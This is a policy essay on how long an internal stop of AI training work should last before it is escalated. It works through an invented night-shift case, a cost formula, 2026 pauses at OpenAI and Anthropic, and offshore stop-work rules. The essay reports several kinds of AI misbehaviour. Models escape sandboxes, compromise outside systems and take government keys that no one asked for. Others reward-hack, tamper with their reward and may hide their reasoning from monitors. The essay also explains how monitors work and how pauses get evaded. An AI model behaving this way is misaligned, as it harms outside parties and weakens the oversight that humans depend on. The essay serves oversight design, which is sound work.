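# How long internal pause powers should last before escalation

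## What a pause power is and which clocks it runs on

A pause power is the authority to stop a defined piece of work immediately, without prior approval. It is internal when the person who has it works inside the organization whose work stops. Many industrial firms give ordinary workers this power, called stop-work authority, and AI developers have begun to write versions of it into their procedures. Whoever stops the work usually acts before anyone knows whether stopping is right, so someone has to decide how long the pause can last on that person's judgment alone and what happens afterwards.

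A training run is the long computation, often on thousands of specialized chips, in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which the model attempts tasks, often with real software tools, and the developer strengthens the behavior that scores well. Deployment is the release of a trained model to customers or to the company's own staff.

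### One night, one alert

In an invented case, an engineer at an AI company is on night duty for a large reinforcement learning run. At 2:10 a.m. a monitoring alert shows that the model has tried eleven times in four minutes to reach an internet address outside its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment where it should stay. The model may be looking for a way out, or a software package may be fetching an update, which has happened before. The engineer cannot tell which, and at 2:25 she stops the run.

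By eight, the chips have been idle for more than five hours and the cause is still unknown. The security specialist who could read the network logs is on a plane until the afternoon. The research manager, who has promised a finished model by the end of the month, wants to restart the run at nine. The company's entire written policy on this is that staff on monitoring duty may stop a run they believe is unsafe.

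That sentence specifies who holds the pause power and, loosely, what triggers it. Nearly everything the engineer and the manager argue about at eight o'clock is missing from the written rule.

| Part of the rule | What it means | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The person, team or automatic system that may use the pause power | The engineer on night duty |
| Trigger | What justifies a stop | A belief that the run is unsafe; an unexplained alert may or may not be enough |
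| Scope | Which work stops | This run; a sister run on the same software is still going |
| Response time | How soon someone must attend to an alarm or a stop | The engineer took 15 minutes; nobody senior had a deadline for looking at her stop |
| Initial period | How long a pause stands on the holder's word alone | Unwritten; the manager assumes it lasts until he arrives |
| Default at expiry | What happens if nobody decides before the time runs out: work restarts, stays stopped or ends for good | Unwritten |
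| Renewal | Extending a pause beyond its current period, by the same person or another | The engineer wants another day and does not know whether she can grant it to herself |
| Escalation | Passing the decision to someone with more authority or more independence | The manager has more authority, but the deadline is his |
| Restart criteria | The conditions that paused work must meet before it resumes | For the manager, a quiet log; for the engineer, a known cause |
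| Override | A decision by someone else to restart work against the holder's judgment | What the manager will do at nine if the engineer still objects |
| Total cap | The longest a pause may last, renewals included, before someone must make a final decision | None |

Several of these parts are lengths of time that are easy to confuse. One response time can run before the stop, from the alert until someone looks, and another can run after it. The initial period begins only when the work halts. Each renewal adds another period, and the total cap covers them all. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule under which the most serious alerts page staff, who should pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Those 30 minutes are a response time, so they set the latest moment a pause should begin but not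 how long it lasts.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the published proposal closest to the invented case. It concerns a single project, under the US government, to build AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Any technical employee, however junior, could halt a training run. The employee might then have an hour to send the compliance and risk-monitoring teams a written justification, and a credible threat would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. The board would make the final decision on whether to restart the run or extend the pause. The initial period is about an hour, which Hastings-Woodhouse gives as an example and does not derive.

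The same proposal shows why a pause policy needs to state separately what happens when the pause expires. Extending the halt requires a senior signature, which suggests that the run restarts if nobody senior signs. But restarting requires the technical teams to present the board with a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in its setting. That suggests the run stays stopped if nobody acts.

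Other writers omit the clocks or leave them to be set later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." The essay is about pauses across many companies, though the list would also work for one, and it does not include a duration. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, list the length of a stop among the rules still to be written. They want a time limit on each step of escalation and a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, but they do not say how short that stop should be. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, finds that current legal provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect the conditions for restarting it.

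Scope matters to duration because it determines how much disruption each hour of a pause causes. Perez points out that an abrupt stop in a chemical plant can cause the release that operators want to prevent, so the shutdown has to follow a sequence. Halting a single training run is technically simple by comparison. The harder problem is that the activity may continue elsewhere, like the sister run in the invented case. Alaga and Schuett propose a very wide scope in *Coordinated pausing*. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would stop developing and deploying that model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and hold back related publications. Few companies would let a pause that large continue for long on one engineer's authority.

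### Stops of other kinds

Unlike a cancellation, a pause leaves open the possibility that the work resumes unchanged, so the engineer only has to show that there is something to find out, not that the run is dangerous. But if the company permanently gives the stopped run's chips to another project, it has effectively cancelled the run.

Planned review gates also stop work, but everyone knows about them beforehand. Hastings-Woodhouse would put gates before and after pre-training (the first, broad stage of training), before any use of the model inside the project, and before each grant of wider access to systems or data. To pass each one, the technical teams would need a safety case and approval from a supermajority of the board. This puts the burden on the people who want to continue, whereas a pause puts it, at least for the first hours, on a single person who wants to stop.

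A regulator's order comes from outside, and the company cannot overrule it as the invented manager can overrule his engineer. On June 12, 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specifics of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disagreed but complied. It could not sort its users by nationality, Perez explains, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, the last on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter against the bypass that worried the government.

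In a moratorium, several companies agree to stop together. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, one developer's failed test would lead the others to pause work on similar models. Such an agreement needs a way for each party to check that the rest have stopped. It also runs into antitrust law in the United States, where courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without weighing the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a formal pausing agreement might fall under that rule. A company that pauses alone does not raise this concern because it has made no agreement. Felstead also notes that no lab paused after an open letter in 2023 asked every lab to halt training for six months. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace in September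 2026, but this concerns the speed of the whole field and does not settle who may stop a given run at short notice.

Some real cases fall in between. OpenAI halted part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and stopped training again in September (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Both pauses were internal, but OpenAI presents the two-week halt as a company decision about its standards, which is quite different from one employee acting on a hunch at night.

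### What outside holds can still show

Exchanges and regulators have had to choose how long their holds last, and real events have tested those choices. An exchange that halts trading after a sharp fall, or a drug regulator that suspends a clinical trial, is in much the same position as the engineer, because it stops the activity first and investigates afterwards, while people wait to resume. Such cases can help answer how long an investigation takes, what people do as a deadline approaches, and whether they extend a hold out of habit, whoever holds the power.

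The numbers used in other fields don't transfer well to frontier AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues say their design borrows "principles, not thresholds" from banking and market governance. They add that every older analogy fails for frontier AI in some respect, whether because of its speed, its reach across national borders, the irreversible harm it could cause, or a system's ability to read the check and plan around it.

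The plainest difference between a regulator's pause and an internal one is legal force. A trader who ignores a halt breaks binding rules, while a manager who restarts a run breaks, at most, a company policy that his own superiors can rewrite. A hold that lasts ten days when a regulator imposes it might therefore not last one day in a laboratory. Regulators are also more independent. An official does not depend on the company for promotion, but an engineer who repeatedly renews a pause does so in front of the people who will review her work. Evidence from industrial stop-work authority is closer on this point because the people who hold that authority are also employees.

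The June order burdened Anthropic and its customers, but not the officials who issued it. A holder who doesn't share the burden of a stop has little reason to keep it short, which suggests that the periods set for outside powers will tend to be too long as a guide to internal ones. Some may instead be too short, because a legislature may limit an official's emergency hold out of distrust of coercion without a hearing, which has little to do with how long anyone needs to read a log.

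### Two errors, and the price of time

A pause rule can go wrong by stopping safe work or by letting dangerous work continue. As Rosenbacke and colleagues note, a lower threshold for stopping produces more of the first error and a higher one more of the second. No wording of the rule removes the need for judgment. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold because pausing is so intrusive, but they also want to avoid missing any dangerous model, and they leave open how to balance the two aims.

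Even a simple stop can fail through disuse or misuse. Perez describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026, his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, but none pressed the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Pressing the same button without cause can also injure riders.

An escalator's button raises the question once. In the invented case it comes back whenever a clock runs out. If the manager restarts the run at nine, he may be letting a dangerous run continue; if he waits for the specialist, he may be holding up a safe one. A rough formula shows how duration enters. Let *p* be the chance that the alert points to a real danger, *H* the harm if the run restarts with that danger in place, and *c* the cost of each hour at a standstill. Let *q(T)* be the chance that *T* hours are enough to find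 the danger, if there is one, and deal with it. If work restarts automatically after *T* hours, the pause is worth its cost when

*p* × *q(T)* × *H* > *c* × *T*.

A one-hour pause costs little, but while the specialist is on a plane *q(1)* is close to zero, so the company restarts an hour later knowing no more than before. By the next day *q* may be high, but a pause that long costs about twenty-four times as much.

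This assumes that somebody presses the button. Write *u(T)* for the chance that the holder, looking at a given alert, will actually stop the run when a stop lasts *T* hours. The value that the rule delivers per alert is then

*u(T)* × [*p* × *q(T)* × *H* − *c* × *T*].

Lengthening the pause raises *q* and probably lowers *u*. An engineer whose stop delays the company's work by an hour can reasonably use it on a doubtful alert. If it delays work by a week, she may wait for proof, which tends to arrive late. The right length depends heavily on how steeply *u* falls, which is an empirical question.

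Managers also respond to the cost of a pause. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. Under that pressure, a manager who cannot shorten an expensive pause may try to get around it, for example by moving the job to machines the rule does not cover or by taking the most cautious people off the night shift. Rosenbacke and colleagues foresee a less visible method, which is to define the triggers so narrowly that they never require a pause. Making idle time less expensive is part of the remedy, and Alaga and Schuett relay the advice that developers plan in advance which other projects could use the vacant chips.

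Holders of a pause power can also misuse a long pause. Hastings-Woodhouse worries that insiders could sabotage a project under the guise of safety, and cites this as a reason to require senior approval after the first hour. An alternative in the same proposal would let staff request a pause but not impose one, and others would review the request within a short period. This guards better against sabotage, but the run continues during the review.

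A short pause may end before anyone knows the answer, and a long one may be so disruptive that holders hesitate to use it and managers evade it. This conflict is worst when the same clock sets both how long one person's word counts and when the work restarts. Nobody at the invented company has separated the two. The manager reasonably reads the one-sentence policy to mean that the engineer's authority ends when the manager arrives, and concludes that the run should restart at nine.

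## How AI developers paused work in 2026 and what their rules say

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, several times stopped work much larger than the single run the engineer stopped in the invented case, and published some account of what they did. Most of these stops were company decisions, unlike the engineer's, but the accounts give some idea of how long AI work stays stopped and what a developer wants to see before restarting it.

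The table below lists the pauses in order. It draws on OpenAI's August post about pacing, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and, for the September halt, Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). In reinforcement learning, an environment is a practice task with its tools and scoring rule. Inference means running a model to get output, which happens both in testing and during reinforcement learning. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model, and Astra is one OpenAI was developing over the summer.

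| Pause | Length | Condition for restarting | What stayed stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February: reinforcement learning run for Mythos Preview | Anthropic threw away three days of training | Changed environments and an earlier saved copy of the model | Nothing; the run resumed |
| Anthropic, April: all changes to the environments used in production training | About a month | A common specification, and fresh certification of every repaired environment | Flagged environments, until someone fixed them |
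| Anthropic, from April: most new product features, and the usual work of reassigned staff | Until early summer for most teams | Exit criteria for each team | Teams that had not met their criteria |
| OpenAI, July: frontier model inference in research clusters, where a run could execute code or reach the internet | Different for each workload | A check of each workload under new controls | Workloads that needed further changes |
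| OpenAI, summer: reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Hardened environments and wider monitoring | The largest planned run |
| OpenAI, August: Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Open-ended | A move to more secure environments | A "significant number" of workloads on August 18 |
| Anthropic, summer: cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Brief for internal tests; outside tests had resumed by August 31 | Real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes and rules for outside testers | Neither kind of test |
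| Anthropic, summer: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | A new automatic monitor or a manual review | Some high-risk environments on August 31 |
| OpenAI, late September: training of the latest models | No end date announced | Confidence in additional safeguards | All of the halted training, when OpenAI announced the halt |

Neither company reports setting an end date in advance for any of these pauses. The lengths in the table therefore show how long the work took, and they are little evidence of how people behave when a time limit is about to expire.

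### OpenAI from July to September

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, an AI startup. OpenAI initially stopped every frontier model run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. The company restored restricted code execution "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the workloads individually. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed more changes first.

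OpenAI could stop a workload without proving that it was dangerous, but each workload had to qualify separately before it could restart. The manager in the invented case thinks he can only restart the run at nine or leave it idle. OpenAI's procedure suggests he could take a less disruptive course by stopping work broadly and then releasing whatever the staff can secure soonest.

On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. Of the pauses in the table, this one has the clearest basis in an existing rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks,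 requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

The two-week pause was narrower and applied to reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to attack its own research environments to find weaknesses, and to extend its monitoring. When that training resumed, the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI said it wanted to do smaller-scale training and evaluations first to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

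In the previous section's formula, *q(T)*, the chance that *T* hours are enough to find and deal with a danger, rises with time. OpenAI's approach shows that it also depends on what people can do in those hours. Reading logs may be enough to explain a strange network request. But learning whether a model behaves well after more training probably requires some training, so *q* might barely rise after the first few days of a complete stop. Pausing the large run while continuing small ones lets developers keep gathering evidence. OpenAI made a similar choice with Astra when it moved safety and alignment workloads to the secure environments before the others.

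The September halt is harder to reconstruct. Over the summer, OpenAI agents searching federal government websites did things no one had asked them to do. At the Department of Education, they found developer keys for accessing government data, though they gathered only public information. In another case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI disclosed on Friday, September 25, that it was reviewing these incidents, and within hours it paused training of its latest models. The halt probably came weeks after some of the behavior that prompted it.

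OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," according to Condon, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. This condition depends on OpenAI's confidence but doesn't specify what would justify it. The manager in the invented case could meet such a condition at nine o'clock without looking at a log. Three days later, OpenAI published much more specific guidelines, which also changed what happens when an alert goes unanswered.

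### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to a series of automated investigators, each using more computing power than the last, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have half an hour to show conclusively that the alert is false.

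A run could therefore continue for up to an hour after the monitoring system first detected something. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives the same two half-hours, from a briefing for reporters. At the pace of the invented case, eleven attempts in four minutes, a model would try to reach an outside address 165 times in an hour. The hour does no harm if the sandbox blocks every attempt, but it is far too long if the fourth one gets through.

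The best feature of OpenAI's rule is its burden of proof. The invented company's policy lets staff stop a run they believe is unsafe, so an engineer who is merely puzzled may think she has no grounds to act. Under OpenAI's rule, failing to reach a conclusion in time is reason enough to stop. Nobody has to estimate the chance of real danger or compare it with the cost of idle chips. This should raise *u*, the chance in the earlier formula that someone looking at an alert stops the run.

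The published wording is less clear about what counts as a conclusion when the three teams disagree. If the researchers are sure that the alert is false and the security staff are not, the wording does not settle whether one team's doubt is enough to stop the run. A sensible reading is that one team's doubt should be enough, since a disputed answer is hardly conclusive, but a research lead with a deadline could read it the other way.

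The evidence is also a problem because part of it is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. This may be the quickest thing to check at night, but Fortune notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that such reasoning does not always reflect what drives a model's behavior. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. Even so, a model's own harmless explanation seems a weak basis for calling an alert conclusively false.

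A time limit of this kind starts only for runs that are monitored. Before the summer, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal coding agents and the largest training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as Sol, another OpenAI model, and for any use of Astra with tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it covers, so the pause rule takes up computing power even in weeks when nothing is paused.

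Under OpenAI's September 28 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the affected run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a time limit, the journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. In August, the run kept going unless a person stopped it.

However, acknowledging an alert takes much less effort than investigating it. A half-awake engineer can meet the deadline by tapping her phone, and the run continues. The automatic pause therefore covers cases where nobody responds, but the company still needs something like the 30-minute rule to make the person who responds reach a decision.

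OpenAI had also made the stop itself faster by November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company said on November 18 that it trains models in environments without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet. For research workloads, a mechanism halts the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If the half-hours from August still apply, those 35 seconds are about one percent of the longest delay between detection and stop. Nearly all the rest is time for the monitoring system to raise the alarm and for people to decide.

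In describing the 30-minute rule, OpenAI does not say who may end the pause once the three teams have stopped a run. A team that can't rule out a problem by 2:40 a.m. might be in the same position as the hypothetical engineer when it faces a manager at 9 a.m.

### Anthropic's rollback, freezes and partial restarts

In February, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking in the Mythos Preview training run. Reward hacking is when a model finds ways to score well in training without doing the task. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved before the behavior appeared, changed the training environments, and resumed. It lost three days of training.

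A rollback is a partial substitute for a pause. In the notation of the earlier formula, a company that stops the run for an investigation of *T* hours loses *c* × *T* whether or not the problem is real. If it lets the run continue and discards the work only if the problem is real, it loses *p* × *c* × *T* on average. With a one-in-ten chance of a problem and a three-day investigation, the company would lose 72 hours of computing with a pause and an expected 7.2 with a rollback. A research manager could reasonably question whether to pause at all.

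Whether to stop a training run while investigating a problem depends on where the harm is. If a model picks up a bad habit in training, the company can remove it by restoring an earlier checkpoint, but only if someone notices in time. Anthropic did not detect reward hacking in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training. Restoring a checkpoint also does nothing for an outside company whose systems the model has broken into. This suggests letting a run continue during a long investigation if the problem stays inside the model, but stopping it quickly if the model could reach outside systems.

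Anthropic's April freeze had a different cause. The company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated tools flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and reviewers began to fall behind. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in a fraction of runs, which it tries to avoid because doing so could teach a model to conceal its real reasoning. So it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the underlying software.

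During the freeze, Anthropic asked the owners of environments to test and repair what they had built, so the people who most wanted the environments back could shorten the wait. Each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could enter another training run. The company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for problems and reinstated those only after someone had fixed them.

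The reassignment of staff that spring worked in a similar way. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers, along with researchers from model training, to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work. By early summer, about two months in, most but not all teams had met them. A fixed end date would have released every team at once, including those that were not ready. But Anthropic has not published the criteria, so outsiders can't easily judge how demanding they were or whether anyone relaxed them later.

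The summer pauses followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own cyber evaluations. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built automatic monitors. In evaluations, the monitors block a suspicious tool call before it runs, end the task and alert a person.

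This last measure is a pause power that works automatically and stops only one task at a time. It needs no time limit because the interrupted task never resumes. A false alarm ends only one test attempt out of thousands, so it does little damage and managers have little reason to object. A stop that covers an entire training run can't be final in the same way, so somebody eventually has to decide whether to lift it.

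By August 31 most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning was running again, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for an updated monitor. OpenAI had also left similar work paused when it restarted two weeks earlier. A published pause length, such as "two weeks", therefore covers only the work that restarted first, and the work that caused the most concern was paused for longer. Estimates based on these figures are likely to be too low for how long an investigation of the riskiest work needs.

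### Flags that people wrongly dismissed

Pausing work and taking time to review it does not guarantee a correct decision. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags from an automated monitor as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say how many cases there were or how long the reviewers spent on each flag.

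To find out what flawed environments can do to a model, Anthropic deliberately trained one on 80 real environments that models had exploited in earlier training or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, the resulting model showed a tendency to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and advise on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much.

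One wrongly dismissed flag would do much less damage than this, since the experiment concentrated 80 bad environments in a single training process. But the result does show that mistaking a real problem for a false positive can do real harm, and under OpenAI's 30-minute rule staff must make the same kind of judgment under more time pressure. The requirement to show conclusively that nothing is wrong should help, but a person who sees many harmless alerts in a month may come to regard a familiar pattern as conclusive. In the invented case, a software package fetching an update had set off the alarm before, so the engineer would have had an easy reason to dismiss the new alert.

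Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make the flags more precise. The owners know best how an environment should behave, but they have an interest in keeping it in use.

### Who may stop work under the written policies

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organization METR, includes conditions for halting development among the elements these policies share. Typically, a developer commits to stop if a worrying capability appears before the protections against it are ready. The company makes this commitment, which does not specify what an individual employee may do at a given moment.

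Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, the company's experts assess the risks of its models in a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance.

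However, the board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the danger. This gives people who are more independent a required vote on one kind of decision to proceed, but the policy gives them no such role when an employee has stopped a run and an executive wants to restart it.

Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of its competitors. The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival's progress could therefore end the delay even if the safety work were unfinished. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. That may be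 right about the industry as a whole, but it gives a pause an unusual restart criterion that nobody working on the paused model can satisfy.

Anthropic (2026) says in its online record of policy changes that it remains free to pause development outside the listed circumstances whenever it considers this appropriate. Staff can report suspected violations of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to investigate promptly and protect them from retaliation. At least one board member must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. This may be a good way to object, but work continues during the investigation.

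OpenAI's older documents also leave the decision to the company's leadership. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes how response teams investigate and contain safety incidents. An employee's concern can start this process. But the framework's risk procedures apply to models that OpenAI has released and only in some cases to models in internal use, so the framework leaves out much of what happens during a training run.

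Neither Anthropic's policy nor the *Frontier Governance Framework* sets an initial period for a pause or a rule for renewing one. If an engineer stopped a run at 2:25, neither text would protect her pause until a certain hour or limit how long she could continue it. In practice, her manager's seniority would probably decide how long the pause lasted.

OpenAI's September guidelines go furthest toward filling this gap, though they do so for senior people. A team must prepare a safety case before it starts or continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Another staff member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to a panel that includes a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. As described, any one of them can veto the run. The senior leader responsible for the run is also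 personally accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and performance reviews take this into account.

The dissent report is useful because it assigns someone the task of objecting. An employee who might otherwise look obstructive for arguing against a colleague's run is seen as doing her job. But the report is written on a schedule, and problems can arise at any time. The guidelines also call for a plan to pause all related runs as soon as someone discovers a problem, such as a new security flaw, that could invalidate the safety case.

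The source mentions no expiry for a veto and no procedure for overruling one. A chief scientist's veto might therefore last indefinitely, which is reasonable enough for someone with that much authority and information. The on-call teams can stop a run quickly and the senior panel can stop it for a long time, but no rule covers the hours after the night staff have acted, while the senior people are asleep or on a plane.

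### A deadline that Anthropic moved

Anthropic's experience with testing shows how a deadline can affect the quality of an investigation. The first version of its policy required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024, after a year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It said that the extra days had let the teams improve their elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full capabilities, and had produced better results. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

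Anthropic's explanation is plausible because testers who run out of time can easily miss an ability that a better prompt would have revealed, and a reader can't tell from the results whether the model is weak or the testing was hurried. The company admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before it answers. According to the policy's changelog, the three-month cycle had also led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

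Anthropic's remedy was still out of proportion to the delay. The company was three days late on a three-month interval, or about 3 percent, and it doubled the interval. A short extension with a written reason would have covered the delay. Anthropic also judged its own lateness, and it concluded that the risk had been minimal.

A tight deadline is more dangerous in a pause than it was for the 2024 tests. When those tests ran late, nothing happened automatically, so the teams could finish their work properly and report the delay afterwards. If a paused run restarts at a fixed hour, an investigator who needs three more days doesn't get them, and the developer goes ahead on the basis of her hurried finding that there was no problem. The harm a short deadline does therefore depends on what happens by default when it expires, and other fields have chosen quite different defaults.

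### Improvised decisions and the case for flexibility

The pauses of 2026 seem improvised. OpenAI announced its 30-minute rule in the same post as the two-week pause, after the Hugging Face incident showed it needed one. Its guidelines on safety cases came three days after the September halt. At both companies, the people who stopped the work also set the conditions for restarting it and decided when they had met them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) asked whether the labs are willing to slow themselves down or whether financial ambition will win. It also noted that Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened that language in February.

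Anthropic's public position in August also fits poorly with its later account. On August 19, Axios reported the company's argument that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer. Some were probably on hold when it made the argument. If a company can pause important work for weeks without outsiders noticing, outsiders can't tell whether it pauses often enough.

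OpenAI disputes part of this account. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stressed its new measures were more than a reaction to Hugging Face and were part of a broader tightening of standards as models become more capable. The Astra slowdown partly supports OpenAI's position, since its framework already required safeguards. Although its pauses were improvised, OpenAI accepted what it called great cost and delay, and it kept its largest run on hold when it could have restarted everything together.

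The companies' main argument for flexibility is that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. Such rules might well require the wrong tests within months. Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which protections will then be adequate, and that fixed lists of controls proved too rigid. OpenAI treats the safety cases of aviation and nuclear power as a goal to work towards, because new behavior emerges at each level of AI capability.

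This is a good argument against fixing the restart criteria in detail, and probably against fixing a date on which work must resume, but a much weaker one against deciding who reviews a stop and how soon. Anthropic already sets deadlines for other tasks under the same uncertainty, since it doesn't know in advance what its reports will contain. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. When it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analyzed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. When an outside reviewer examines a Risk Report, Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days. It could also commit to having someone senior review an engineer's stop within a set number of hours.

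## Giving the power to people who will use it

A deadline for reviewing a stop has no effect until somebody stops the work. The AI companies' 2026 accounts cover the pauses that happened but not the alerts that somebody checked and did not act on, so we can learn little from them about *u(T)*, the chance in the earlier formula that a holder stops the run. Companies in older industries have much longer experience of letting ordinary workers stop a job. Researchers have interviewed some of those workers about when they do it, and in one case accompanied them on the job to observe.

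### The US offshore rule

Oil and gas companies in US federal waters must give everyone on a facility the authority to stop dangerous work. The requirement is in federal regulations 30 CFR 250.1930 and 250.1931, which date from 2013 according to the eCFR, the government's online edition.

A worker may stop a job or decline a task if they see an "imminent risk or danger," meaning a condition, activity or practice that one could reasonably expect to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives the notice to stop must comply immediately, with no exception for senior staff. The person in charge of the job must then make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way.

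Each facility must have one person with "ultimate work authority," and only that person can restart the work, after determining that the danger does not exist or no longer exists. Everybody must know who this person is at all times, including when the role passes to someone else. If several facilities are attached or close together and working on one operation, a single person must have authority over all of it.

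The decision to resume must be put in writing as soon as practicable. Companies must also document their stop-work training and keep those records for two years. But neither section requires the worker who stopped the job to write anything, so whoever wants to restart has to do the paperwork. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would instead have the employee who halts the run do it.

Neither section sets a minimum or maximum length for a stop. Work stays stopped until the person with ultimate work authority decides, and that person has no deadline. A restart after two minutes would comply if the person had honestly determined that there was no danger. In the invented case, a manager with this authority could restart the run as soon as he arrived. He would still have to reach a conclusion about the danger and record it, which is more than the company's one-sentence policy requires.

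The offshore trigger would suit the night engineer poorly, because she does not know whether the danger is imminent or even whether there is any. Some employers require less certainty. According to United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), a guide for local unions, the Southern Company lets its workers stop a job when control of a risk "is not clearly established or understood." At Bayou Choctaw, a federal oil storage site, Department of Energy inspectors (2026) saw supervisors frequently remind workers that they could stop if they were unsure of a step.

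California's rule for oil refineries lets any employee, including a contractor's, recommend a shutdown to the operator in charge of a process unit, and lets that operator order one without management's permission. A similar division of power might work well for a large training run. A junior researcher who noticed something odd could take it to the engineer on duty, who could pause the run without asking anyone.

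### Workers who have the authority and don't use it

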